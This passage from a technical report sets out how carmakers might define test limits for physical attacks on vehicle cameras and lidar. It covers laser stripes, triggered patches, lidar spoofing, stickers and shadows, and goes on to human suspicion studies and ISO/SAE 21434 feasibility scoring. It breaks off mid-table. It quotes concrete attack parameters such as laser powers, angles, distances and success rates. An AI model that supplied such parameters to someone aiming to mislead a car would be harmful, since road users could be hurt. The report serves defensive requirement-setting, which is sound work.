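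With a rolling shutter, a flash of light aimed at the lens may affect only some rows of the picture. Suppose a sensor with 1,080 rows starts a new row every 28 microseconds and so takes 30 milliseconds to work through the picture. A flash reaches every row whose exposure overlaps with it, so the number of affected rows is

$$n = \frac{t_{\text{exposure}} + t_{\text{flash}}}{t_{\text{row}}}$$

With an exposure of 0.5 milliseconds, a 1-millisecond flash affects about 54 rows, or 5% of the picture. That is enough to cover a stop sign 39 metres away, which is 32 pixels high in the running example. The same flash affects about 400 rows with an exposure of 10 milliseconds, and all of them with 33 milliseconds.

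Narrow stripes therefore need short exposures, which cameras use in bright light, while the spinning display needs the long exposures they use at night. A laboratory has to test in both conditions to detect both the stripes and the display. It also has to use the car's own camera, because a flash may appear in only one of the exposures that the sensor merges.

Traffic lights are an obvious target for coloured stripes because their meaning depends on colour. *Rolling Colors* (2022) aimed lasers at cameras so that a stripe covered the traffic light in the image. Across two recognition systems and five cameras, the attack turned red into green in at most 30% of cases and green into red in at most 86%. It worked over consecutive frames against a moving vehicle from more than 40 metres away. Mistaking red for green is more dangerous because the car may drive into crossing traffic, so a requirement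 should set a separate maximum failure rate for each type of error.

The flicker must also stay synchronised with the camera's frames, or the stripe drifts up or down the image. In *L-HAWK*, Liu, Liu and colleagues describe a defence in which the sensor starts each frame at a random row, so that the stripe jumps around. The stripe would still appear, but the defence would break up the long runs of affected frames that a hiding attack needs. Tests should specify ranges for flash duration and repetition rate, and include stripes at the height where the sign or traffic light appears.

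### Patches that light or sound switches on

A triggered patch misleads a camera only while a second signal distorts the image, so other passing cars are less likely to reveal it. Liu and colleagues use a laser stripe as that signal. *TPatch* (Zhu, Ji and colleagues, 2024) uses ultrasound to disturb the motion sensors that some cameras rely on to steady the picture. The camera then corrects for movement that is not there, which blurs the image.

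Liu and colleagues report a success rate of 91.9% at 50 metres, compared with 59% at 7 metres for the sound-triggered patch. Both figures average the hiding and appearing attacks, using the best 50 consecutive frames of each video. The table lists the two attack types separately and adds the sound-triggered patch's result at 5 metres.

| | Sound, 5 m | Sound, 7 m | Laser, 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|
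| Power of emitter | 40 W | 40 W | 70 mW |
| Hiding attack | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| Appearing attack | 98% | 48% | 83% |

Zhu and colleagues measured the 59% at 7 metres, the greatest distance they tried. At 5 metres, their patch did better than the laser-triggered one. Sound energy at 7 metres is about half that at 5. The laser works from farther away, but the success rates are not evidence that it is a better trigger.

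The 50 metres is the distance from the laser to the car. The patch, a poster 60 cm square, was only 15 metres from the car at the start of the drive and 1 metre at the end, and the car moved at 5 km/h. In tests with a stationary car, the appearing attack had practically no effect when the patch was more than 12 metres away. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the patch's size in the image, about 31 pixels at 13 metres. The running example's camera would show the patch at that size at about 32 metres. A distance limit for this attack therefore needs one figure for the laser and another for the patch, and the patch's range follows from pixels on target.

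Using the best 50 frames also makes the result look better. At 30 frames a second, those frames cover 1.7 seconds of a video that lasts about 10 seconds. Over the best 150 frames, the average for the laser-triggered appearing attack falls from 83% to 44%, while the hiding attack stays at 98%. An appearing attack may need only 1.7 seconds, but that is probably too short for a hiding attack.

In a separate test, Liu and colleagues drove at up to 50 km/h and counted all frames between 15 metres and 1 metre from the patch.

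| Speed | Frames counted | Hiding attack | Appearing attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 150 | 100% | 85% |
| 30 km/h | 50 | 92% | 66% |
| 50 km/h | 25 | 84% | 52% |

They attribute the decline to the difficulty of keeping the laser on the camera. These are among the few physical attacks on cameras at normal town speeds, though the last row is based on 25 frames. They used a dashcam, and the brightest light in their tests was 2,237 lux.

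Raising the laser's power did not always raise the success rate. With the appearing patch 10 metres away, success averaged 60% at 30 mW, 78% at 50 mW and 64% at 70 mW. It fell at 70 mW because a stripe that is too bright covers the pattern instead of activating it. Testing only at the maximum permitted irradiance could therefore miss the worst case. The angle between the beam and the camera's axis affected success more than the laser's distance did. Success averaged 87% at 15 degrees and 35% at 45 degrees, but fell only from 70% to 63% as the laser moved from 10 to 30 metres away.

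The trigger may also cause much of the effect without the patch. Liu and colleagues suggest that a green stripe hides stop signs easily because it destroys their red colour. A test should therefore include the laser on a sign without a patch. In Zhu and colleagues' equivalent control for sound, blur without a patch hid the stop sign in only 3.3% of the best 150 frames.

For sound, the equivalent of irradiance is the sound pressure at the camera within a stated frequency band. Loudspeaker power is a poor substitute because the power needed rises with distance. Zhu and colleagues needed 0.08 watts at 5 cm, 7 watts at 1 metre and 40 watts at 6 metres. As cameras they used two phones with image stabilisation, which reacted to different frequencies, and they drove the car at no more than 15 km/h. The attack applies only to cameras that use motion sensors to steady the picture. If a car's camera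 does not, the carmaker can document that and skip the test.

Inspections are unlikely to find these laser-triggered patches in advance. Three published patch detectors recognised at least 99% of them while the laser was on and fewer than 5% while it was off. A carmaker that relies on such a detector must therefore test it with the laser on.

### False and missing points in lidar

In a lidar, a timing error of 1 nanosecond moves a point by 15 cm, and an attacker's pulse has to be bright enough to register as an echo. Average power is an especially poor limit for such pulses, because a source that emits 50-watt pulses of 5 nanoseconds, 10,000 times a second, averages only 2.5 mW. The limit should include the peak irradiance at the lidar's window, the pulse duration and the number of pulses per second.

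Creating a false object at a chosen distance takes precise timing, because each point has to appear in the right place. Removing a real object takes less precise timing, because false returns only have to crowd out the true ones or shift them to distances that the software discards.

A scanning lidar accepts light mainly from the direction it is facing, so an attack creates false and missing points in a wedge around the attacker's direction. The wedge has to cover an object to hide it. At 20 metres, a pedestrian half a metre wide takes up about 1.4 degrees and a car 1.8 metres wide about 5 degrees. A requirement could limit angular coverage by stating the width of the wedge in degrees, and let the laboratory choose how to produce it.

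The attacker also has to keep the beam on the moving car. If the emitter stands 4 metres to the side of the path of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the direction to the car changes by 22 milliradians a second at 50 metres and 139 at 20 metres. For a beam with a spread of 1 milliradian, that is 22 and 139 times its own spread every second. Sato and colleagues considered the need for accurate, continuous aiming a major practical obstacle to earlier lidar attacks, and chose to light up a stationary sign instead.

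Earlier work concentrated on one older lidar model, but *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (2024) measured nine lidars from two generations. Newer models may vary the interval between their pulses or give the pulses a signature that an echo has to match, which makes false objects much harder to place. The study still found a removal attack that worked on them. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle at High Speed and Long Distance* (2025) added automatic tracking and tested attacks on a car driving at 60 km/h from up to 110 metres away. Its removal attack succeeded at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres from the hidden object.

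Stopping from 60 km/h within 20 metres takes a deceleration of about 7 m/s², which is emergency braking. At a comfortable 3 m/s² the car needs 46 metres, so the attack continued after the car had passed the last point where it could brake comfortably. Difficulty in aiming is therefore no longer a good reason to leave lidar attacks out of a requirement, though it still affects how likely they are.

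Lidar models differ so much in their defences that results from one do not carry over to another. A bench test with a stationary lidar can find the irradiance at which real points start to vanish, and a smaller number of driving tests can confirm it. The pass criterion should allow for a car that detects the interference. The car has reason to slow down when the lidar data contain a noisy or empty wedge, but not when they show clear road.

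### Laser safety classes as a limit

The laser safety classes in the international standard IEC 60825-1 can serve as a scale for requirements. They rank laser products by the harm their light can do to people. For continuous visible light, the upper limit is 1 mW for Class 2, 5 mW for Class 3R and 500 mW for Class 3B, and anything stronger is Class 4. One possible requirement is that the car must withstand any laser up to Class 3R, roughly the strongest pointer that American rules allow. Laboratories already know the classes, and manufacturers print them on the label.

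The classes are based on the danger to eyes and skin, not the effect on a sensor. The limits assume an eye with a 7 mm pupil, and Class 2 relies on people blinking or looking away, which they do not do for invisible infrared light. An infrared source can be fairly harmless to people and still fool a camera, which is one reason Kühr and colleagues chose LEDs.

A Class 3R limit would also exclude all the successful laser attacks on signs and patches described above. Sato and colleagues changed pixel values with 2.4 mW but needed at least 17 mW to fool a model. Liu and colleagues used 30 to 70 mW. The powers that fooled models fall in Class 3B, and both teams used laser modules that could emit more.

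Laser safety rules constrain sellers and testers but not attackers, and sellers often break them. In 2013 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported that it had tested 122 laser pointers and that about 90% of the green ones and 44% of the red ones failed to meet federal safety rules. Someone who buys a pointer labelled 5 mW may therefore own a much stronger laser without knowing it.

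Safety rules can make a test weaker than the threat. Sato and colleagues moved their laser to 1.5 metres from the sign in daylight, partly to stay within their safety constraints. Requirements that limit irradiance at the lens ease this conflict, because a laboratory can produce the same irradiance with a weaker source on an enclosed bench.

The limit still depends heavily on the choice of equipment. With a spread of 1 milliradian, a 5 mW pointer gives about 2.3 W/m² at 50 metres. At 200 mW, the maximum output of the laser Liu and colleagues used, the figure is about 91 W/m². The carmaker has to justify a figure in that range by what laser an attacker could plausibly obtain and keep pointed at a moving car.

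## Attacks people can see but would not find suspicious

People can see stickers, posters, shadows and projected patterns, unlike an infrared spot on a stop sign, yet research papers often call these attacks "stealthy" too. A carmaker might reasonably want to exclude from its requirements any attack that a passer-by would recognise and report. Whether a requirement can do that depends on what "stealthy" means, and the papers use the word for at least five different properties.

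### Five meanings of "stealthy"

An attack is invisible if a person who looks straight at it sees nothing, unnoticed if people could see it but pass by without registering it, and unsuspicious if they notice it but take it for something ordinary. An attacked sign is still readable if a person gets the right message from it. An attack does not prompt a takeover if a driver supervising an automated function sees the scene and leaves the function on.

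The table applies the five properties to objects a driver might pass in daylight. Most entries are judgements, because few researchers have measured these properties.

| | Faded sign | Graffiti on a sign | Sticker band round the rim | Altered advertisement | Infrared spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Unnoticed | Often | Rarely | Often, at speed | The poster no, the change yes | Yes |
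| Unsuspicious | Yes | Yes, it looks like vandalism | Unclear | Yes | Nothing to judge |
| Sign still readable | Until badly faded | Depends on what it covers | Yes | No real sign involved | Yes |
| No takeover | Likely | Less likely if it hides the symbol | Likely | Likely | Likely |

The faded sign has almost every property in the table, though no one attacked it. Marks that raise no suspicion may still be removed, since a road crew may clean graffiti off a sign without imagining that anyone meant to mislead a car. Ji and colleagues put their band on the rim because drivers look at the middle of a sign. This placement is meant to keep drivers from noticing the band, and the same reasoning would not apply to a maintenance worker on a ladder.

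Nassi and colleagues describe their change to a lottery poster as "stealthy and unobservable to humans", but they did not test this on anyone. People would notice the poster, which is meant to attract attention, but they would miss the changed number because they have no original to compare it with. The driver-assistance device also misread an unaltered number. Nassi and colleagues mention a Tesla that mistook a Burger King sign for a stop sign.

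An attack that creates a false sign counts as a perception attack only if people don't read it as a real sign. If people also read a poster as a stop sign, the poster is a forgery and the car has made no perception error.

The equipment used in an attack can also look suspicious, even when the pattern it makes does not. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* claims stealth only for the sunlit stripes on the road, not for the canopy that creates them or the person who put it up. The canopy in the road test was 12.5 metres long.

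### Four studies with human participants

Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, printed a pattern of white dirt on patches that look like road repairs. The pattern makes a lane-centring system, which normally keeps the car in the middle of its lane, steer out of the lane. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, attacked adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the vehicle ahead. Their attack alters camera images inside the car's software, but they also asked people about a printed patch from earlier research. The shadow paper and Ma and colleagues' work on false-sign posters, which fooled two production cars, also include studies with people.

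| Study | Participants and material | Question or task | Result | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sato and colleagues | 100 online, still images of a road patch | Would you take over? | Under 25% yes for the most visible pattern | About 15% or less for a plain patch, at an earlier moment |
| Zhou and colleagues | 30 in a parked car, image of a printed patch | Would you take over? | 80% yes | None reported |
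| *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* | 60, videos of simulated drives | Press a key if anything looks abnormal | 20% noticed the stripes on a clear day, 15% on a wet road | 14% pressed the key on a clear day without stripes |
| Ma and colleagues | 121, images of false signs | Is there a real sign here? Is this image likely in daily life? | 21% and 41% yes for the new poster | 90% saw a real sign in an image of one; none for the second question |

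Sato and colleagues recruited drivers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and told them the survey was about road surfaces. Each participant imagined riding with lane centring on and saw images from 3, 2.5, 2, 1.5 and 1 second before the car would leave its lane. The last image showed the moment just before the steering started to go wrong. At 2.5 seconds or earlier, fewer than 20% said they would take over, even for the most visible of the three patterns. For the two fainter patterns, participants chose to take over about as often as they did for a plain patch.

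The team accepted only people who would leave the system on when the road had no patch. This removed careless answers but also cautious drivers, so the takeover rate among all drivers could be higher. The sample size adds uncertainty too. If 24 of 100 people take over, the true rate could plausibly be from 17% to 33%.

These patches were 5.4 metres wide and 24 to 36 metres long, so each covered between 130 and 194 square metres, yet most participants still accepted them as part of the road. Area is therefore a poor guide to whether people will find a patch suspicious.

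Zhou and colleagues showed 30 people an image of a large printed pattern that another team had fixed to the back of a truck, and 24 said they would take over. The true rate could be anywhere from about 63% to 91%, still far above the rate for the road patch. The comparison does not prove that computed patterns make people suspicious, because they did not show an ordinary picture on a truck, such as an advertisement. The participants had also judged several doctored videos in the same study, which may have made them more alert.

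In the shadow study, the researchers told participants that the study was about driving videos in different weather, revealed its real purpose afterwards, and excluded anyone who had guessed it. Participants pressed the space bar when something looked abnormal and again when it seemed to be over. This is a better test of noticing than asking people directly, which tells them where to look.

On a clear day, 20% of participants reacted to the stripes and 14% reacted to a video without them. These rates are not quite comparable, because the first counts key presses while the stripes were in view and the second counts any press during the video. The paper gives no control rate for the wet road. Its headline figure, that 83.6% missed the stripes, fits its separate rates of 85% on the wet road and 80% on a clear day only if wet-road trials heavily outnumbered clear ones.

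Ma and colleagues asked separate questions about two properties that other papers merge. An older poster design that included the word STOP did best on the second question, with 63% of people calling it likely in daily life. But 68% also took it for a real stop sign, so it was closer to a forgery. The new poster, which has pictures such as pandas worked into the design, did better than designs without lettering, which scored 12% to 18% on the second question.

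Even so, 59% of participants did not think the new poster was likely to appear in daily life. Ma and colleagues call it stealthy because it scored better than the alternatives. They did not ask the second question about an ordinary logo or a piece of street art, which might also have scored below 100%. The answers also do not show what people would do, since someone can find a poster odd and walk on.

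### What the studies miss about a driver at speed

A still image draws attention to the part that was altered. Zhou and colleagues showed participants altered videos on the car's display, then single frames from the same videos, some of them enlarged. For the two faintest versions of the attack, nobody would have taken control of the car after watching the video, but up to 20% would have after seeing an image. By this comparison, studies that use still images, such as the one on road patches, overstate how often drivers react to an object's appearance.

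Other omissions have the opposite effect. A driver can also feel the steering pull, see a wrong speed limit on the dashboard or notice that the car is not slowing down. No participant in the four studies was in a moving car, and a wrong answer had no consequences. Real drivers may be quicker to take over when they feel a car drift towards a barrier, or slower after an hour without a system mistake.

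The shadow videos showed motion, but at only 8 to 10 km/h when the stripes were present. At 50 km/h, a driver would see the same stretch of road for about a fifth as long. The researchers removed all other traffic to keep attention on the road, which also made the stripes easier to spot. However, 88% of the participants were under 28, and half had never used an automated vehicle.

Online studies also don't control how large a sign appears to participants. A sign 762 mm wide spans about one degree of a driver's view at 40 metres. In a photograph viewed on a phone or laptop at home, the sign can appear several times larger or smaller than that, and the researchers don't know which.

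Whether a driver can stop an attack depends as much on the time available as on how the attack looks. Sato and colleagues' patches pushed a simulated car out of its lane in about 0.9 seconds on average, while the usual estimate of a driver's reaction time to a road hazard is 2.5 seconds. Drivers who wait until the car starts to drift are too late, so only those who distrust the patch beforehand can prevent the accident. By contrast, when Zhou and colleagues simulated an attack that replaced the camera's view with an old recording, a driver who stepped in 2.5 seconds after it began prevented every collision.

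The stop sign lies between these cases. In the running example, the car should start to react 39 metres from the sign at 50 km/h. If the driver sees at that point that the car has not reacted and takes 2.5 seconds to respond, the car covers another 35 metres. That leaves 4 metres to stop, but even hard braking at 8 m/s² takes 12 metres. A driver who reacts within about 1.9 seconds can still stop at the line. A driver who expects to stop may well be that fast, but none of the four studies measured how quickly such drivers react.

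### The case for and against a suspicion limit

Suspicion affects how many cars an attack reaches. A rough estimate of the number of cars that an attack misleads without the driver stepping in is

$$N = q\,s\,T\,p\,(1-u)$$

Here *q* is the number of cars that pass each day, *s* is the share of them with a vulnerable function in use, and *T* is the number of days the attack stays in place. *p* is the attack's success rate per approach, and *u* is the share of drivers who take over in time.

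As an invented example, if 5,000 cars pass a patch each day, 10% of them are vulnerable and the attack succeeds on 10% of those, it misleads 50 cars a day before any driver intervenes. If the patch alarms 80% of drivers enough to intervene and is removed after one day, 10 misled cars go uncorrected. If it alarms 20% and stays up for 30 days, 1,200 do. Both patches fool the car's software equally often, so nearly all the difference in harm comes from how people respond to them.

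The best argument for a suspicion parameter is that people are likely to remove suspicious attacks sooner. Without the parameter, a test programme could put as much effort into garish posters that would be removed within hours as into stickers that would stay up for a year. The parameter would also direct effort to cases where the car performs worse than a person, who sees nothing wrong because the scene still makes sense to them.

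However, suspicion affects only *T* and *u*, which describe road maintenance and drivers. A vehicle test measures *p*, which does not depend on suspicion. If a requirement excluded the patch that 80% of drivers would react to, the car could still fail every time for the other 20%.

Nobody supervises a driverless car, and its passengers won't inspect road repairs, so *u* is zero. People outside the car can still have the object removed, but in the example the patch misleads 50 cars on its first day even if a crew removes it that evening.

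Attackers may not care whether anyone becomes suspicious, as Gilmer and colleagues argued about stickers on stop signs. Someone who wants to cause a single crash on a particular evening needs the attack to last only minutes, and can switch off a projector or laser afterward and leave nothing behind. A requirement limited to unsuspicious attacks would assume a more careful attacker than this.

Judgement also varies with place. A sticker on the rim of a sign would hardly stand out on a city street where the poles are covered in stickers, but it might on a rural road with clean signs. Panda graffiti could pass as art in one district and be reported to the council in another. Two laboratories with different panels could therefore disagree about whether the same patch is suspicious, which a threat parameter is supposed to prevent.

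A suspicion limit may not restrict the attacker much. In the simulations by Sato and colleagues, the two more visible dirt patterns succeeded in all 80 scenarios and the faintest in 78, so making the pattern three or four times fainter on average barely reduced its success. However, the team also redrew the real lane lines on each patch to make it look like legitimate work, and reported that the attack would have been easier without them.

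On balance, how suspicious an attack looks should help decide which attacks to address first, but it is a poor pass-or-fail limit. A carmaker can use it to argue that a poster is a smaller risk than a discreet sticker, as long as the argument doesn't rely on an attentive driver when the car has none.

### Substitutes a tester can measure

A panel of people can establish whether an altered sign is still readable. The tester shows them the sign at the size and for the length of time a driver would see it, then asks what a driver should do in response. If they answer correctly, the car should also be able to read the sign. If 59 people all answer correctly, the tester can be 95% confident that at least 95% of similar people would. If one person makes a mistake, the panel has to grow to 93 with no further errors to support the same conclusion.

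The panel needs to see a clean sign as a control. In Ma and colleagues' study, only 90% of participants said that an image of a clean stop sign contained a real stop sign, perhaps because the word "real" made some of them look for a trick. With that question, a clean sign would fail a 95% rule. The tester should therefore ask what the sign means and compare the answers for the altered and clean signs.

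For false signs, the limit would apply to the share of people who take the object for a real sign. If a requirement covered posters that no more than 25% of people mistake for a real sign, it would include Ma and colleagues' poster, at 21%, and exclude an older design, at 26%. Among 121 people, the two designs differ by about six answers, and the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way. A threshold of 50% would be safer because it is far from the results for every design Ma and colleagues tried.

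A readable sign can still look suspicious. The black and white stickers used by Eykholt and colleagues look odd, but a person can still read the stop sign under them. Testing readability rather than suspicion is an advantage for a vehicle requirement, because the panel's answer depends much less on local taste and does not assume that anyone will intervene. The limits on area and colour are still needed, because the panel only excludes cases in which a person could not have read the sign either. Those cases belong in the tests for covered and missing signs.

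Time until removal is closer to what people mean by suspicion because it reflects what they did. A road authority could calculate it from repair logs, for example as the median number of days from the first report of a sticker to its removal. But the logs omit stickers that nobody reported, which are the ones that matter most, and putting test stickers on public roads would endanger traffic. None of the four studies measured how long anything stayed up, so a figure in days would be a guess. It also would not cover projected light.

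Inspection intervals give a rougher estimate of how long a change could last, but they are easier to obtain. If crews check every sign on a road once a year, a change they would repair on sight could last up to a year. Inspections don't limit how long a change lasts if crews would tolerate it.

Testers can base a test on that last observation by listing the defects that road authorities tolerate. Every road authority leaves some damage in place, such as slight fading, dirt, scratches, a tilted post or a small sticker away from the symbol. The authority or the carmaker can set physical limits for these defects, including the area fraction, the colour difference ΔE from a new sign and the tilt in degrees. The tester then searches for the most harmful pattern within those limits. Nobody has to judge whether the result looks suspicious, because the authority has already decided that a sign in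 this condition can stay up. Cars will also encounter signs in this condition when no attacker is involved.

Sato and colleagues' rules for their road patches could serve as a model for such a list. They allowed only shades of grey, kept the dirt darker than the painted lane lines, redrew any lane line that the patch covered and let the pattern occupy at most half of the surface. A tester could check all of this with a colour meter and a ruler. Their results also give a first link between a measured change in the road surface and people's reactions. The three patterns changed the surface by an average of 1.8%, 3.3% and 7.1% of the brightness scale. At 2.5 seconds before the car left its lane, the takeover rate was under 15% for the first two and under 20% for the third. These data come from a single stretch of road and are too limited to set a threshold, but a larger study could extend them.

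An attacker can do more damage than the list allows, and the sign will still mislead cars until a crew arrives. The list can therefore set the minimum that a car must withstand, but the wider limits on area, colour and light still apply. The list omits infrared spots because no inspector would see them.

It also does not cover advertisements, which are not defects. Testing against them requires a separate collection of lawful objects that have already misled cars, such as the Burger King sign and the lottery numbers. A laboratory could print these at full size and add new ones as drivers report them.

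## From attack-feasibility ratings to physical limits

A manufacturer that follows ISO/SAE 21434 has to rate how easily someone could carry out each attack. This rating measures the attacker's effort, but a test needs physical limits, in units such as square centimetres and watts per square metre. If those limits followed from the rating, the manufacturer could justify the size of a sticker or the strength of a laser with an assessment it already has to make.

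### Scoring the attacker's effort

A non-binding annex to ISO/SAE 21434 gives three example methods for rating attack feasibility. The most detailed is the attack-potential method, which comes from ISO/IEC 18045, a manual for evaluating the security of IT products. ISO/IEC (2026) has since published a new edition of the manual. To apply the method, the analyst chooses a level for each of five factors and adds up the points. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) lists the example values from ISO/SAE 21434.

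| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Specialist expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

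Elapsed time includes the time needed to find the weakness and to develop and apply the attack. Knowledge refers to how closely the manufacturer guards the information the attacker needs. Window of opportunity refers to the kind of access the attacker needs and how long it lasts.

A total of 0 to 13 points gives a high feasibility rating, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. Attacks rated high are the easiest to carry out, so a car that withstands only those meets the weakest requirement on the scale.

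### A street sticker under the two simpler methods

The attack-vector method uses only the attacker's route to the target. It rates an attack over a network high, one from an adjacent position medium, a local one low and one that needs physical access very low. The third method borrows a formula from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rank software flaws:

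$$E = 8.22 \times V \times C \times P \times U$$

*V* stands for the same route, *C* for the complexity of the attack, *P* for the privileges the attacker needs, and *U* for whether a user has to help. Each is a number below 1, with higher numbers for easier conditions.

Suppose someone puts a sticker on a stop sign in a public street. The attacker needs no account on the car's systems and no help from the driver, so *P* and *U* both have their maximum value, 0.85. If the analyst treats the sticker as a physical attack, *V* is 0.20, and *E* is 0.91 for an easy attack or 0.52 for a complex one. The standard rates scores up to 1.05 very low, which covers both. Breier and Hou show that no physical attack can score above 0.91, so the two methods agree on any sticker treated this way.

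The analyst could also reason that the attacker touches the sign, not the car. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* explains that the attack-vector method considers the distance between the attacker and the item. The person who put up the sticker may be far away when the car arrives. If the analyst chooses "adjacent", the attack-vector method rates feasibility as medium. CVSS gives 2.84 for an easy attack and 1.62 for a complex one. If the three upper bands are equally wide, the first score is medium and the second is low, so the methods now disagree by one band about the complex attack.

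The choice between "physical" and "adjacent" matters more than the choice of method, since it moves the attack-vector rating by two bands. Neither method takes into account the sticker's size or pattern. For an attack rated "physical", the standard's example risk matrix gives a risk value of 2 out of 5 if the potential harm is severe and 1 if it is major or moderate. A carmaker using either method could therefore document street stickers as a minor risk and never set a limit for them.

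### The same sticker at 18 points and at 1

The attack-potential method can distinguish between attackers, such as one who computes a new pattern with full knowledge of the car's detector and one who prints a published pattern. The table leaves out elapsed time for now.

| Factor | Computes a white-box pattern | Copies a published pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Expert, 6 | Layman, 0 |
| Knowledge | Strictly confidential, 11 | Public, 0 |
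| Window of opportunity | Easy, 1 | Easy, 1 |
| Equipment | Standard, 0 | Standard, 0 |
| Total | 18, medium | 1, high |

If one attacker computes a pattern and another prints the published copy, the car's camera receives the same image when either puts it on the same sign. The rating therefore measures the attacker's effort and gives no information about the strength of the attack, so a test laboratory could not use the rating alone to decide which pattern to print.

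Elapsed time widens the gap between the first attacker and the copier. The first attacker's total rises to 19 points (medium) if the work takes a week, 22 (low) if it takes a month and 35 (very low) if it takes six months. The copier needs an afternoon and stays at 1. Most of the increase comes from the step between one month and six months, which adds 13 points.

Breier and Hou found the same pattern in attacks on the chips inside vehicles. One of their examples uses an electromagnetic pulse to disrupt a security check in a car computer. The first attacker scores 27 (very low feasibility). With the chip's protection unchanged, someone who repeats the published procedure scores 11 (high) on a spare unit, 15 (medium) in a workshop or 21 (low) on a stranger's car.

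The 11 points for knowledge are also debatable, because they apply only if the carmaker keeps its detector strictly confidential, and the software in some cars is public. An attacker who targets the open-source openpilot can have full white-box access for 0 points, which lowers the total from 18 to 7. For other cars, Breier and Hou would score knowledge as public unless there is evidence that an attacker cannot recover the information from a unit of the same type.

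Another experiment shows how much this one assumption can change a feasibility rating. Qazi Mairaj ud din and Ahmed (2026), in *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434*, simulated two attacks on a car's internal lane-keeping messages, one by an attacker with the car's design data and one by an attacker without it. Both pushed the car about 1.25 metres off its intended path, but the first scored 21 points (low feasibility) and the second 8 (high feasibility). The knowledge factor accounted for only 7 points of the difference. The other 6 came from expertise and elapsed time, because an attacker who needs less information also needs less skill and preparation.

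A transfer attack is harder to score. An expert who computes a sticker on a public detector needs no confidential knowledge, and the attack scores 7 points before elapsed time is added, which is a high feasibility rating. But most such stickers failed in the production-car tests. The method rates the effort behind a successful attack, so the analyst should include the time spent on patterns that fail. If finding one that works takes six months, the total is 24 and the rating is low. Under the scores of EVITA, an older European project on vehicle security, six months adds 10 points instead of 17, and the same attack is rated medium.

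### A review that rated published camera attacks

The largest set of worked ratings for camera attacks is in the 2024 review by Kühr and colleagues. The text counts 35 attack papers, but the results table has 38 rows, which matches the review's 42 security papers minus the four that only propose defences. The review rates 13 of the 38 attacks as low risk, 12 as medium and 13 as high. It used the attack-potential method but dropped elapsed time and treated the tested distance as the window of opportunity.

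The team left out elapsed time, arguing that its meaning is distorted because most of the attacks exploit properties of the hardware. This is equivalent to giving every attacker 0 points for that factor, which suits someone who copies a published attack. But the review also adds 11 points for white-box knowledge, which only the person who computed the pattern needs, so its scores mix the two attackers. Without elapsed time, the highest possible total falls from 57 to 38 while the bands stay the same, so some attacks look easier than they would under the full method.

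Distance is an understandable substitute measure for attacks with a laser or a projector, because an attacker who can work from 80 metres has more places to stand, but it suits stickers badly. The review gives 0 points for a tested distance under 100 metres, 1 for under 10 metres, 4 for under 1 metre and 10 for under 10 centimetres. The same sticker therefore scores 4 if photographed from 90 centimetres and 1 if photographed from 9 metres. Neither score reflects how long the attacker has to stand at the sign. Attacks through the car's software score 10, the same as attacks tested from under 10 centimetres. Kühr and colleagues explain that these attackers first have to break into another part of the car, but that work could count as expertise and time in the standard's scheme.

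The review also adds its own level, which assigns 5 points to a grey-box attacker with partial knowledge. The standard's nearest levels are 3 and 7 points. With the review's value, an expert with specialised equipment and partial knowledge, working from under 100 metres, scores 15, which is a medium feasibility rating. With the standard's 3 points, the total would be 13 and the rating would be high.

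Small scoring differences also affect the sticker ratings. One white-box sticker attack, with standard equipment and a distance under 10 metres, has a risk value of 2. That value fits only if the review assumed multiple experts, which gives 20 points and a low feasibility rating. With one expert, the total would be 18 and the rating medium.

Both sticker attacks in the review have a risk value of 2, while both projector attacks have the highest value, 5. The projector attacks rank higher because they were black-box, meaning the papers assumed an attacker without knowledge of the model's internals. But someone who copied either sticker would need neither the model nor a projector. The review is useful for comparing the papers on one scale, but a carmaker should not use its ranking to decide which physical attacks to test first.

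### Turning points into physical limits

No standard appears to publish a mapping from these ratings to physical quantities. ISO/SAE 21434 does not mandate specific technologies or solutions, according to iTeh Standards' *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering*. The standard's example scores contain no areas, distances or light levels. The mapping below is illustrative. Its points come from the standard, but its physical values are assumptions or come from the experiments described earlier.

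#### Equipment

The attacker's equipment limits how strong an emitter can be. Of the two lasers compared earlier, a mapping could treat the 5 mW pointer as standard equipment and the 200 mW module as specialised, so that moving up one level would raise the irradiance limit by a factor of 40. The laser safety class on the label is only a rough guide to the equipment level. Displays or beam trackers that the attacker has to build would count as bespoke.

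The scale ranks equipment by how easily the attacker can get it, so equipment at the same level can vary widely in price. The two projectors in the earlier calculation cost $3,200 and $44,379, but both could count as specialised because anyone with the money can order them. At 7.5 metres, the cheaper one gives 800 lux and the expensive one would give about 2,400. The requirement therefore has to name a light output or a budget as well as the equipment level.

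Equipment sets almost no limit on the size of printed patches. An A4 sheet from a home printer covers 13% of a 762 mm stop sign, but a dozen sheets cover the whole face, and a print shop can make a poster of that size. The equipment level may limit the material instead. Paper is standard equipment, while film that reflects headlights as a real sign does might count as specialised.

#### Window of opportunity

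Access to the sign limits where a patch can go, how many pieces it can have and how long an emitter can stay in position. If the lower edge of a 762 mm stop sign is 2.1 metres above the ground and the attacker can reach to 2.3 metres, the attacker can reach only the lowest 20 cm of the face, about 21% of its area. A ladder brings the rest within reach. It is standard equipment, but using it takes more time and attracts attention, so it belongs under window of opportunity. The table shows one way to set the levels.

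| Window of opportunity | Patch | Projector or laser |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited, 0 | Anywhere on the face, any number of pieces | In place all night with a clear view of the sign or road |
| Easy, 1 | Anywhere on the face, what one person can attach in ten minutes | In place for an hour |
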